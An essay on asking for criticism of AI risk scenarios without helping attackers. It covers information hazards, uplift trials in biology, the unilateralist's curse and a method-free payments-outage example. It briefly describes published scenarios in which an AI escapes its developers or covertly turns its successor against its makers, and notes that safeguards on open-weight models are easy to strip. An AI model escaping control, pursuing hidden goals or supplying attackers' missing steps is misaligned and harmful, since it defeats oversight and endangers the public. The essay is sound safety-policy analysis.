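# Gathering criticism of public AI risk scenarios without helping attackers

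## AI risk scenarios and the danger in asking for criticism

An AI risk scenario is a step-by-step account of how artificial intelligence could lead to serious harm, published so that others can learn from it or dispute it. Some scenarios are stories with characters and dates, while others are a few lines in a company's safety policy. Both kinds describe a chain of causes from a new capability to a harm. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) call mapping such a chain "scenario building" and distinguish it from risk estimation, which assigns a probability and a size of damage to each step.

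Researchers, think tanks and AI companies all write scenarios. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an essay on the computer scientist Boaz Barak's blog, discusses two of the best known. In the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares imagine Sable, an AI system that escapes its developers and eventually makes the Earth uninhabitable for humans. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* follows a series of AI models that each help build the next, until one secretly turns its successor against their makers' wishes. Not every scenario ends in disaster. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI possible futures*, a think tank's set of scenarios meant to help with present decisions, includes one in which AI hits its technical limits.

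The essay on Barak's blog gives a practical reason to write down several scenarios and compare them. A measure that makes one bad outcome less likely can make another more likely. For example, the risk of misuse is a reason to restrict access to the strongest models, but the risk that a few people will seize power is a reason to spread access widely. A government that relies on a mistaken scenario may therefore choose a remedy that causes harm of its own.

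### What an author needs from critics

No single author knows enough about software, economics, institutions and human motives to check a whole scenario alone. The replies to Sable and *AI 2027* give a fair picture of what outsiders can supply:

- Timing. Diego Basch, a sceptic, bet the AI Futures Project $100 that AI would not reach its "superhuman coder" milestone by the end of 2028.
- Probability. A story built from the likeliest event at each point can still be unlikely as a whole. The AI Futures Project conceded this with an example: if a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest each have a 30% chance, a scenario will leave all of them out, yet at least one will probably happen. (The chance is about 66% if the events are independent.)
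- Causal order. Anton Leicht argued that AI companies must first succeed with products in public, because otherwise investors will not pay for the later steps. *AI 2027* has the decisive progress take place behind closed doors.
- Motives. According to *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, current models misread or overdo the task in front of them, but by and large do not pretend to do it while covertly pursuing an unrelated goal. The AIs in both stories do exactly that.
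- Technical feasibility. Steve Newman noted that *AI 2027* squeezes roughly a century of research into a year or so. Every part of the research process would have to speed up about equally, and a single bottleneck would break the forecast.
- Likely defences. The essay on Barak's blog expects warning signs to appear well before an outcome like that of *AI 2027*, which would give people time to act.
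- Missing alternatives. Max Harms objected that the story has one leading American company where he would expect a crowd of close competitors.

These objections are safe to print because they concern the pace of research, the behaviour of investors and the character of AI models, none of which teaches a would-be attacker anything useful. Misuse scenarios are harder because a person has to carry out the steps, and some of the people who might want to do so may read the published objections.

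### Uplift and information hazards

Uplift is the increase in a person's ability to cause harm, compared with what that person could do without the information or tool. Jackson and colleagues describe a method in which analysts first estimate a baseline risk from historical data and then estimate the extra risk that AI adds. They also review Barrett and colleagues' models of AI-assisted cyberattack, in which the extra risk can come from more attackers, more attempts by each attacker, a higher chance of success at each step, or greater harm when an attack succeeds. Safety policies often use the term "meaningful uplift" without attaching a number to it, and Jackson and colleagues regard this as a gap because nobody can enforce such a threshold consistently.

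A written text can give uplift just as software can. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) supplied the usual term, "information hazard", in *Information Hazards*. He defined it as a risk that arises from the actual or potential spread of true information "that may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". Convergence Analysis' *What are information hazards?*, a plain-language guide to the concept, stresses that a text can be an information hazard even if no harm ever follows, because the term refers to a risk. The guide also warns against applying the label to whole fields of research without a specific reason to expect harm.

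Bostrom sorts information hazards by the form the information takes, and three of his forms matter for scenarios. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as a blueprint. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, without details, because a capable reader can work out the rest. For example, demonstrating that a nuclear bomb was possible made others more likely to try to build one. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a public idea or source that attackers had overlooked. Bostrom argues that there are countless ways to do harm, so an adversary faces a long search, and public discussion that concentrates on the worst vulnerabilities shortens it.

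At least one historical case gives reason to take the attention hazard seriously, though it is the easiest of these hazards to dismiss because all the material is already in print. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) cites reporting that al-Qaeda began its biological weapons programme because American officials had voiced so much concern about bioterrorism.

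How much a text helps an attacker depends on who reads it. A lone novice lacks both ideas and skill, and may learn something from a scenario that he would never have thought of himself. A skilled group can fill in many gaps alone but may be stuck on one or two. A state has laboratories, money and staff, and probably knows most of what a public author could tell it, though it can also act on information that smaller attackers couldn't use. Lewis and colleagues conclude that defenders can share easily discovered dangers widely when the likely attackers are few and sophisticated, because those attackers know them already. Sharing is riskier when the likely attackers are many and unsophisticated, since most of them may not reach even an easy insight without help.

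### When the reply is worse than the draft

In a hypothetical scenario, called the payments example here, a small group uses AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) to interrupt a regional payments network for two weeks. The scenario includes an actor, a capability and an outcome, but no method.

Suppose the author asks for comments on a fuller draft. A manager at a payments company replies that the operators rehearse for outages and would restore service in days. A criminologist doubts that people with such skills would choose disruption over theft. Both replies make the scenario more accurate without helping the group. Then a security engineer writes that the plan would fail at a particular step, explains why, and adds what would work instead. The engineer's reply may well be the most careful criticism of the three, but it also repairs the plan.

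Lewis and colleagues point out that many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and that the piece hardest to find is the most hazardous to reveal. They do not apply this point to criticism, but it suggests the main reason that asking for criticism is so dangerous. Suppose a plan has four steps that must all succeed, three with an 80% chance each and one with a 5% chance. The whole plan then succeeds about 2.6% of the time. A text that raises one of the easy steps to 90% brings the total to only 2.9%, while a critic who replaces the weak step with one that works half the time brings it to about 26%. The numbers are invented, but fixing the weakest step generally helps far more than improving an easy one. An amateur's draft tends to contain the easy pieces, and the experts whose criticism is most valuable are the people who know the hard one.

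Bostrom's definition of an information hazard supports the same conclusion. It covers only true information, so an accurate correction to a draft can be an information hazard even though the mistaken step it corrects is not.

Nuclear secrecy is the closest precedent. *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, forbids people with access to nuclear secrets from confirming or expanding upon the technical accuracy of such material when it appears in open publications, because comment can do greater damage. By this reasoning, even a simple confirmation reveals too much, since an attacker with ten rumoured designs and no way to test them would gain a great deal if an expert identified the correct one.

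Silence can also reveal sensitive information. The Department of Energy's *"No Comment" Policy on Classified Information in the Open Literature* (2014) warns staff that a selective "no comment" may confirm a secret, and advises them to refuse whole types of question instead. Staff may collect public articles on a sensitive subject, but must not collect only the ones that contain secrets. A reviewer who criticizes nine steps of a scenario and skips the tenth makes a similar selection. Unlike nuclear officials, who work from guides that list what is secret, the critic of an AI scenario usually has no such list.

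So the useful test is whether a criticism would help an attacker repair the plan. Arguments that a scenario is improbable, too fast, badly motivated or easy to stop are usually safe. Saying only that a step would fail is mostly safe too. Explaining why it would fail is less clearly safe, since the explanation tells the attacker what to work on, and offering a working substitute is plainly unsafe. Advice to defenders can also be unsafe when it is specific enough, because a description of the gap they should close also shows attackers where it is. Bostrom observed that the better a defensive discussion identifies the greatest vulnerabilities, the more an adversary can use its conclusions.

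### Writers who hold back

People who write about AI risk run into this problem. One, who was planning research on how specific AI capabilities relate to risk, asked on a public forum for earlier work on communicating such risks without giving people ideas. Someone replied bluntly that it cannot be done, except perhaps with a small, vetted audience. In another discussion, a commenter complained that warnings about AI persuade fewer people because they lack detailed scenarios, then admitted to withholding several "very specific" ones for fear that publishing them would make them more likely to happen.

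That commenter was told, as people often are, that governments and large technology companies have surely thought of these scenarios already and almost nobody else has the power to carry them out, so publication mainly raises awareness. This argument is reasonable for states but poor for novices, for the reason Lewis and colleagues give, and it gets weaker as AI tools supply skills that novices used to lack. *Self censoring on AI x risk discussions*, a post by another writer with the same worry, makes a better case for speaking up. It compares the self-censor to a chess player who defends against imaginary threats, or gives up more to stop real ones than they are worth.

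Biosecurity experts questioned by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours for its *Anonymous answers* also disagreed about whether current practice is too cautious or not cautious enough. One thought that people underestimate bad actors, but that experts must still discuss the threats, without giving instructions for carrying them out.

AI companies also face this problem, because reviewers press them to publish more detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company half marks for its published risk models. The company had listed its threat scenarios for each area of risk but kept them general for security reasons. The reviewers wanted it to publish the causal pathways too, with sensitive parts removed, so that experts could scrutinise them. Both positions are sensible, because an expert needs the pathway to find a mistake and an attacker needs it to copy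 the plan.

Withholding information can itself do harm. Bostrom points out that a clumsy attempt to hide something can draw attention to it, since an adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the secret is valuable. Withholding information can also make errors harder to detect. Lewis and colleagues describe a 2013 case in which researchers reported a new type of a known toxin and said that existing antitoxins would not neutralise it. They withheld its genetic sequence because no treatment existed. This limited the number of laboratories that could work on a treatment. When other laboratories eventually received samples, their results contradicted the original findings on both how different the toxin was and whether antitoxins worked against it.

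## Judging whether a scenario or its criticism would help an attacker

Whether a text gives uplift depends mostly on facts outside it, such as who reads it, what they already have and what they could find without it. An author can go through these facts in order before publishing a scenario, and a critic can do the same before sending a comment:

1. Who could use the text to do harm?
2. What do they lack now?
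3. Does the text supply it?
4. How easily could they find it elsewhere?
5. How bad would the result be?
6. Can defenders act on the text, and how soon?

The questions rest largely on the work of Lewis and colleagues, who wrote for biologists deciding what to publish. A scenario and a comment on it need separate answers, since the comment may supply what the scenario left out. If an early answer shows that the text gives its likely misusers nothing they lack, nobody needs to estimate how bad an attack would be. Nonlinear, an incubator for projects meant to benefit the long-term future, summarises a shorter procedure that begins with the size of the possible effect and considers rarity only if the effect is large. That order works well for sorting ordinary research but less well for catastrophe scenarios, because nearly all of them are severe by design.

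### The attacker and the missing piece

Some information is useful only to a state. Lewis and colleagues give the example of nuclear weapons, which only a large, state-like actor could build, even if everyone knew exactly how. One person, by contrast, could exploit a flaw in banking software. Withholding a detail therefore helps most against weak attackers. In its plan for layered defences against AI-enabled biological attack, the research institute RAND (2026) expects that cutting off materials and information may stop a lone individual, but that a well-funded group or a state is more likely to be deterred by higher costs or a greater chance of getting caught.

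Attackers may lack something other than a secret fact. Lewis and colleagues note that the hardest piece of a plan may be a broadly useful innovation, or tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people pick up by doing the work. Information can also substitute for other resources, such as people. A comment explaining how three people could do the work of thirty contains no secret in the usual sense, but it may help a group of three more than any secret would.

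The usual mistake in judging whether attackers could find information elsewhere is to treat "technically public" as "widely known". Nonlinear warns that people tend to assume others know what they know. A harmless fact also becomes hazardous when the technique it depends on gets cheap. Since nobody can unpublish a text, Lewis and colleagues advise judging the hazard by likely future trends as well as present conditions.

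The more severe the possible harm, the more benefit a disclosure must offer. In 2013, researchers withheld a toxin's genetic sequence. Lewis and colleagues thought the worst case was a new weapon of terror rather than a global catastrophe, so the balance might favour at least limited disclosure. They were stricter about a 2001 case, in which Australian researchers working on mouse control produced an altered animal virus that killed even vaccinated mice. The worst case there was a human disease that vaccines could not stop, and Lewis and colleagues argue that "raising the alarm" must clear a higher bar when civilisation is at stake. In both cases, they look for the form of disclosure that most helps defenders relative to attackers.

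### Evidence that misuse is likely

Lewis and colleagues usually treat uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, because underestimating a hazard does more harm than overestimating it. That rule alone would stop almost any discussion, so an author also needs evidence about how likely misuse is. *The PPOu Framework* (Goldstein and Sastry, 2024) describes how to collect such evidence about AI systems by examining plausibility, performance and observed use.

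Plausibility means that someone could use the system for the malicious purpose even once. Researchers usually test it by red-teaming, or attacking the system as an adversary would, sometimes using another AI model to do the probing. A success is informative, but a failure proves little, since a better prompt or an added tool might have worked. Goldstein and Sastry call this the capability elicitation problem. They suggest a safety margin, which means treating a system that comes close to doing the harmful task as capable of it.

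Performance covers how well, cheaply and reliably the system does the job compared with what attackers already use. Researchers measure it with benchmarks (fixed sets of test questions), experiments on people and models of an attacker's costs. Comparing the system with existing tools is essential. In a 2023 exercise, students got a chatbot to suggest potential pandemic pathogens, and policymakers took notice, although nobody had checked whether a search engine would have done as well. Later studies that made the comparison had more mixed results. Researchers can also run experiments outside the laboratory, although they cannot ethically give real attackers a new tool and watch what they do. In one such experiment, two researchers sent letters written by people and by AI to 7,132 American state legislators, who answered the AI's letters only a few per cent less often.

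Observed use is what people actually do with the system. Evidence of it comes from incident databases, journalists and other investigators, and companies that monitor their users. This evidence can correct bad guesses about motive. In the 1980s, American government analysts feared that public encryption code would help the Soviets break into US networks, but the threat that emerged was criminals using encryption to avoid detection. However, undetected misuse may differ from detected misuse, and attackers who ignore a tool today may use its successor.

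The framework applies fairly well to texts. An author can ask whether any reader could act on the scenario, whether it offers more than a search would turn up, and whether attackers have ever used this kind of writing. But Goldstein and Sastry wanted to estimate likelihood, so severity needs separate treatment, and they concede that performance tests often leave out defences. They also warn that red-teaming can create the danger it is meant to find. Similarly, if an author asks a colleague to fill in a scenario's missing step to see whether it can be done, the colleague may work it out.

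### What early publication costs

*Info hazard guidance for biosecurity discussions* (Bakerlee and Alexanian, 2024), a guide for people new to the field, uses a hypothetical example to calculate how much a single disclosure could add to risk. In the example, a design for a new biological weapon accounts for 5% of the risk of biological catastrophe over the next 30 years. If nobody publishes the design now, others will rediscover it and it will be widely known in 10 years, which leaves 20 years of exposure. Publishing it today would make that 30 years. The guide assumes that risk grows in proportion to exposure, so publication would increase the design's contribution to the risk by half.

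The effect on total risk depends on what the 5% means. Bakerlee and Alexanian word it as a share of the total. If the total is 10%, the design contributes 0.5 percentage points, publication raises this to 0.75, and the total rises to 10.25%, a relative increase of 2.5%. But they write that publication could add 2.5 percentage points, which is correct only if the 5% is an absolute probability, so that the design alone has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and publication raises it to 7.5%. For a 5% share of a 10% total, their figure is ten times too high. Their warning still holds, because a quarter of a percentage point is an extra 1-in-400 chance of catastrophe.

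To break even, publication must bring enough benefit to lower the risk from 10.25% back to 10%, a cut of a quarter of a point, or about 2.4% of the total risk. A lesson that improves defences against many threats might do that. If the lesson helps only against this design, it must cut the design's contribution by a third, from 0.75 points to 0.5.

More generally, if others would reveal the idea *t* years into a period of *T* years, publishing it now raises the exposure from *T* − *t* years to *T* years. To break even, publication must reduce the threat from the idea by the fraction *t*/*T*. Over a 30-year period, that is only about 3% for an idea that would come out after one year, but 83% for one that would stay hidden for 25 years. For a criticism of a scenario, the reduction includes only what defenders do because of the criticism and would not have done after reading it in a private message.

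Bakerlee and Alexanian doubt that the benefits are often so large. Engineers can usually patch a software flaw, but a weakness in biology is much harder to fix. The best response to a specific threat may also be a general measure that people had already planned, such as cleaner indoor air.

Their example leaves out any defence that starts with disclosure, and adding one changes the result. Suppose defenders could neutralise the design five years after learning of it. The period of exposure would then be five years whether the design was published today or rediscovered in ten years, so early publication would not lengthen it. Telling only the defenders would be better still, because their defence would be ready before the design became known.

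### When any one of many people can publish

Often several people know of a hazard, and each can reveal it alone. Bakerlee and Alexanian point out that even if twenty-four people independently think of a hazard and keep quiet, the twenty-fifth can still spread it irreversibly. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the 25 has an independent 5% chance of publishing. The chance that all of them stay silent is 0.95²⁵, or about 28%, so the chance that somebody publishes is about 72%. In this situation, known as the unilateralist's curse, the decision effectively falls to whoever is most optimistic about publishing, even if nearly everyone else thinks it unwise.

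Asking for criticism can increase the number of people who could release the material. If each reviewer independently has a 5% chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one does is about 23% with five reviewers and 72% with 25. To keep the overall chance at 5% with 25 reviewers, each reviewer's chance would have to be about 0.2%. Reviewers who share the same facts and habits will tend to make the same decision, which lowers the 72%, but an open call for comments is unlikely to select people with shared habits.

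By the same calculation, if 24 other people may publish, there is a 71% chance that at least one will, so the twenty-fifth person's silence changes the outcome less than a third of the time. This may seem to excuse publishing, but Bakerlee and Alexanian reply that other people may take a very long time to reach the same idea. Darwin thought of natural selection about 20 years before Wallace. Publishing first also does not stop a less responsible person from publishing. They recommend consulting others before acting, and the arithmetic supports this. If the 25 agreed to publish only when a majority was in favour, the chance of release would be practically nil.

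### Does public discussion give attackers ideas?

The most direct evidence is a 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, to an associate. Bakerlee and Alexanian quote it and link to a 2004 article in *The Atlantic* on the contents of an al-Qaeda hard drive. Al-Zawahiri wrote that al-Qaeda became aware of biological weapons only when its enemy drew attention to them by "repeatedly expressing concerns that they can be produced simply". The reporting that Lewis and colleagues cite is about the same programme, so it isn't a second case.

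One message can show that the attention hazard is real, but not how often it occurs. This message is unusually good evidence of motive because it comes from the attacker, though al-Zawahiri may have simplified the story for his reader. The quoted words explain why al-Qaeda took an interest but don't show how far it got.

Lewis and colleagues also cite Japan, which concluded that biological weapons must be useful when Western powers publicly renounced them in the Geneva Protocol, and began its own programme. Nonlinear mentions a kind of product tampering that had long been feasible and suddenly became frequent after publicity, although that publicity concerned an actual crime. People remember these cases because harm or an attempt at harm followed. An extremist who reads a warning and loses interest leaves no message for a journalist to find, so nobody can work out how often publicity has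 this effect.

The evidence justifies care about what a scenario emphasises, but it is too weak to justify silence. Al-Zawahiri was apparently impressed by the claim that the weapons were easy to make. If he was typical, a sentence such as "any amateur could do this" is among the most hazardous in a scenario, and critics do not need it. Mentioning broad dangers that are already widely discussed draws little new attention to them. Bakerlee and Alexanian list well-known topics that they consider generally safe to discuss, and often note what further detail would change their minds. For example, they consider it fine to say that some suppliers fail to screen their customers, but not to name those suppliers.

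### Measuring uplift in a laboratory

Researchers can run uplift trials instead of relying on anecdotes. They give one group an AI model and a similar group only what everyone already has, usually ordinary internet access, and see which does better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) describes a study based on this principle. It involved 527 teams of non-specialists and covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

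*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of AI assistance in hands-on laboratory work. The researchers recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to the internet and AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters off, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone through 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that modelled the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials and equipment. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

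Hong and colleagues defined success in advance as completing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), against five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference well within chance. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The clearest gap was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis planned after seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74 times, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62 times.

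The trial is better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to finish the core tasks. Because so few people in either group finished them, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The participants' behaviour may partly explain the weak effect. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching. Two fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to a model, and those who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

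Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and they did the tasks separately rather than as one project. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The participants were also all novices. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI because they ask more precise questions and can judge the answers. A co-author of the trial, writing for the evaluation group METR (2026), says that it addressed only one threat, novices doing laboratory work, and that it would be much harder to study how AI helps experts design something new.

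By late 2026, the study's most serious limitation is its age. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined the participants' conversations and notebooks for one task that begins with choosing materials, a step that needs only a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having chosen correctly, but the notebooks showed that only 29 had started the lab work with a plan that could work. Twelve of those 29 succeeded, or 41%, compared with 21% when all 56 are counted. Bad advice from the models therefore explains some of the failures that observers had attributed to poor manual skill, although nobody can know how many of the other 27 would have failed anyway. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes.

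*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues more broadly that biosecurity should not rely on attackers' lack of laboratory experience. The trial still offers a baseline for what novices can do with the internet alone, but its estimate of uplift is for models from mid-2025.

Results were very different for work on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested novices on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets with expert scores. This study was smaller, with 57 participants, and it measured answers rather than anything made in a laboratory.

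Even a reliable uplift figure does not measure risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters expected that if a future trial showed fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would be only twice as high.

### What capable AI does to a withheld detail

Authors have traditionally published the general idea and withheld the details. Capable AI weakens this approach because it makes those details easier to obtain and a bare hint easier to use.

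Jasper Götting of the biosecurity group SecureBio argues in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that typing a question and receiving a complete answer is very different from searching for the pieces and probably failing. He was responding to early sceptics, who argued that chatbots only repeat what a search engine could find. Safeguards do not reliably stop chatbots from giving out information that could be misused. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting it. According to RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, have capabilities in this area quite comparable to those of frontier models, and removing their safeguards is cheap and easy.

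Leaving the method out of a scenario protects less when an AI model can help an attacker work it out. As an invented example, suppose an attacker needs both an idea and a method. He has a 10% chance of thinking of the idea and, once he has it, a 5% chance of working out the method, so his overall chance is 0.5%. A scenario that gives him the idea but not the method raises this to only 5%. If an AI model gives him a 50% chance of working out the method, the same scenario raises his overall chance from 5% to 50%. Withholding the method then removes about half the danger, rather than nearly all of it.

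Withholding a detail still has some value, because an attacker who must ask a hosted model for it may be noticed. RAND's plan includes this kind of monitoring, though it can't cover a model running on the attacker's own computer. Steph Guerra of RAND also stresses that information is only one small step towards a biological attack, because the attacker must still obtain materials, build and test the weapon, and release it.

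An attack on software has fewer such barriers. AI seems to help more with digital work than with laboratory work, so it could probably add more to a scenario like the payments example than the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests. However, neither biology study measured hacking.

Any judgement about which gaps in a scenario AI can fill also goes out of date. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many test tasks no longer tell models apart and that recent gains are mostly on the difficult ones. If a model failed to fill a gap last year, the scenario's author has little reason to think current models can't fill it.

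### The payments example

A hostile state probably needs nothing from a public scenario about a payments network. A more worrying reader is a small group like the one in the story, which has AI agents and some skill but does not know how to keep such a network down for two weeks. The draft does not explain how, and it draws little new attention to payment systems because everyone knows they attract criminals. A two-week outage would seriously harm a region, but the region would recover. The defenders are few, easy to identify and able to change their systems. The author can therefore publish the draft, preferably without commenting on how easy the attack would be.

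The manager's and the criminologist's comments give the group nothing it doesn't already have. But the manager's comment would need another review if it also explained how the operators restore service, because the group could then plan its attack with the recovery in mind.

The security engineer's substitute for the failing step should not be published. Explaining why the original step fails was a borderline case when the group had to find a substitute by itself. If the group has capable agents to search for one, the explanation is a good hint, so the author should treat it as unsafe too. Saying that a step would fail, without saying which one, is still mostly safe. The risk also depends on where the engineer's knowledge comes from. Outsiders will struggle to find it if it comes from years inside the industry. If it is in a public manual, an AI model may well produce it on request, so withholding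 it achieves less, though pointing to the right page would still save the group a search.

The operators, on the other hand, can use everything in the engineer's comment. If they need three months to close the gap, posting the comment publicly would leave the network exposed for that time. Telling only the operators would avoid this, as long as nobody else finds the gap in the meantime. The scenario's author would lose little, since the author only needs to know that the plan would fail as written.

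## Describing a scenario in general terms that can still be criticised

Most useful comments on the payments example do not depend on how the attack works. The manager only needs to know that service stops, and the criminologist only needs to know who wants to stop it. The author can therefore show the public a version without the method, as long as critics could still prove its claims wrong. "AI might disrupt payments" is safe to publish but too vague to criticise. A category-level description is more useful because it names the kind of actor, capability, obstacle and outcome, and leaves out only the method.

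### Rewriting the payments example

Suppose the author's private notes explain how the group gets into the network and what it does there. To write the public version, the author asks what each passage contributes to the argument. A passage on how the group gets past a safeguard is there to show that the group can now do something that used to take more people, money or skill. The author keeps that conclusion and deletes the rest. Six things remain: the actor, the capability gained, the obstacle it removes, the defenders' response, the outcome and the probability. The result might read:

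> Within five years, a group of about five people with ordinary programming skills tries to disrupt a region's economy. AI agents do work that used to take thirty specialists. Until now, the shortage of these specialists has kept small groups from trying. The network's operators notice the attack within hours and begin the recovery they have rehearsed, but restoring normal service takes two weeks. Meanwhile, most shops and employers in the region cannot make or receive electronic payments. The chance that a group tries is 20%. If it does, the chance that it causes an outage is 10%, and if there is an outage, the chance that it lasts two weeks is 5%. The overall chance is 0.1%.

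The numbers are invented, but a real author should give numbers too, because a critic cannot contradict "might". Critics of this version can still answer many questions:

- Would such a group want an outage, or would it rather steal money?
- Can AI agents replace that many specialists, and if not, when might they?
- Is a shortage of specialists really what has prevented such attacks so far?
- How quickly do operators recover from outages of any kind?
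- How much harm would two weeks without electronic payments do, given cash and other networks?
- What would shorten an outage whatever its cause?

The answers can change the estimate a lot. Suppose the criminologist persuades the author that the chance of an attempt is only 5%, and the manager shows that an outage would last two weeks only 1% of the time. The overall chance falls from 0.1% to 0.005%, and neither critic has discussed how to attack anything. The 10% in the middle is harder to criticise because it depends on the method, which the description leaves out. A critic can compare it with the record of past attacks on similar networks, but can't tell whether this group's plan is better or worse than the plans behind those attacks.

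A rewritten scenario can still reveal too much. The author should describe the obstacle as a kind of resource, such as labour or money, because naming the exact step that AI makes easier would show attackers where to begin. Several general facts may together point to one method, so the author should also reread the finished version as a whole. Asking a friend to guess the method is a poor test, because a friend who guesses correctly then knows the method. If the scenario multiplies three probabilities to get a total, and one of them would reveal an easy target, deleting that one doesn't hide it while the other two and the total remain in print, because anyone can work it out by division.

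### Black boxes and historical cases

Bakerlee and Alexanian suggest leaving out even more. Their guidance allows newcomers to biosecurity to discuss black-box examples, which are threats defined only by their stated effects, such as a hypothetical respiratory virus. The virus might kill 99% of the people it infects, spread as easily as measles, resist every current vaccine, or be contagious for six months before symptoms appear. A discussion group can give it any or all of these properties, but should not speculate about the biology behind them.

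Such an example is useful for testing defences. A plan that relies on spotting sick people fails if carriers feel well for six months, and a plan that relies on existing vaccines fails if the virus resists them. Cleaner indoor air would help in both cases. A similar example for payments is a network that stops for two weeks, with no cause specified. Shops could still work out how much cash they would need, and employers could check whether they had another way to pay wages.

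Describing a threat as a black box means assuming that the threat is possible. Nobody can tell from the description whether a real virus could have these properties, and the guidance rules out the discussion that might settle this. The example can show that a defence would help if the threat appeared, but it gives no reason to expect the threat to appear.

A historical case does give such a reason, because it happened. Bakerlee and Alexanian recommend basing discussions on well-known ones where possible, such as smallpox, the 1918 influenza and the Soviet biological weapons programme. Cases this famous carry little attention hazard, unlike obscure published ones. Historical cases also give a group something to discuss other than new ways to kill people, a topic Bakerlee and Alexanian particularly want to avoid.

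Bakerlee and Alexanian add that historical weapons programmes and published research were mostly enough for them to decide what to work on. They would bet that such decisions rarely depend on how a speculative future threat would work. This is only two people's experience, but they know the field well and had good reason to notice if the restriction had misled them.

History is less helpful for AI scenarios, since no past case shows five people using agents to do the work of thirty. Critics can still use it to check the parts of a scenario that do not involve AI. For example, they can start from records of earlier payment outages when estimating recovery times, though recovery may take longer after an attack than after a fault.

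### Whether finer detail makes a scenario more accurate

The September 2026 paper by Jackson and colleagues suggests that leaving detail out of a scenario often makes it only slightly less accurate. It draws on a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance, who discussed how finely a risk model should divide the path from a capability to a harm. A finer model can in principle capture more of what would really happen, but the participants doubted that this justifies the added complexity when data are sparse, noisy or biased. A detailed model may then give a false sense of accuracy, because its result depends heavily on poorly supported assumptions.

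Part of the problem is that each added parameter can depend on all the others. Jackson and colleagues point out that a model with five parameters has ten pairs that may be correlated, while a model with ten parameters has forty-five. Most current models treat the parameters as independent. This is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too.

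Small errors in the probability of each step can add up to a large error in the probability of the whole scenario. In an invented example, a scenario has ten steps, each with an estimated 80% chance, which gives an overall chance of about 11%. If all ten estimates are ten percentage points too high, the true chance is about 3%, and if they are all ten points too low, it is about 35%. If the author instead describes the same scenario in three broad stages, each with an estimated 47.5% chance, the overall chance is still about 11%, but the same ten-point errors produce a range of only 5% to 19%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but an author who misjudges what AI can do will probably misjudge every step in the same direction.

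The workshop's doubts weaken the case for publishing detail. The usual argument is that the author must weigh the help detail gives attackers against the accuracy it adds. If the data are too poor for detail to improve accuracy, publishing it still helps attackers and has much less benefit. Data on AI catastrophes are especially poor because the events have not happened. However, the workshop's doubts are expert opinion rather than an experimental result, and they concern estimates. Detail can still expose a plain mistake, such as a step that could never work.

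Participants supported sharing high-level findings widely but giving detailed scenarios and parameter values only to trusted technical bodies. They thought a risk model's structure (roughly, which factors it includes and how they depend on one another) may often be more useful to others than its values. The values tend to be more sensitive and to apply less well outside the setting they were estimated for. But participants did not want to publish all of the structure, because a complete chain of attack steps is itself an attack plan. Some also suggested legal protection for people who disclose a scenario in good faith before a defence is ready, since fear of liability gives them a reason to keep quiet.

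For the payments example, this advice favours publishing the three stages (an attempt, an outage and a slow recovery) and being more careful with the numbers. The author can print these numbers because none of them makes the attack look easy.

### Tests that do not reveal their answers

People who test AI models for dangerous knowledge have a similar problem. If they publish a test with its answers, they publish a collection of dangerous facts, but if they keep the test private, nobody else can check their results. Two projects, from 2023 and 2024, tried to avoid this.

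*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) contains 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Each question asks about something that leads up to the most dangerous knowledge, is close to it or is one component of it, rather than about that knowledge directly. Experts removed any question they considered sensitive. Two more experts then checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers reviewed the set against export rules.

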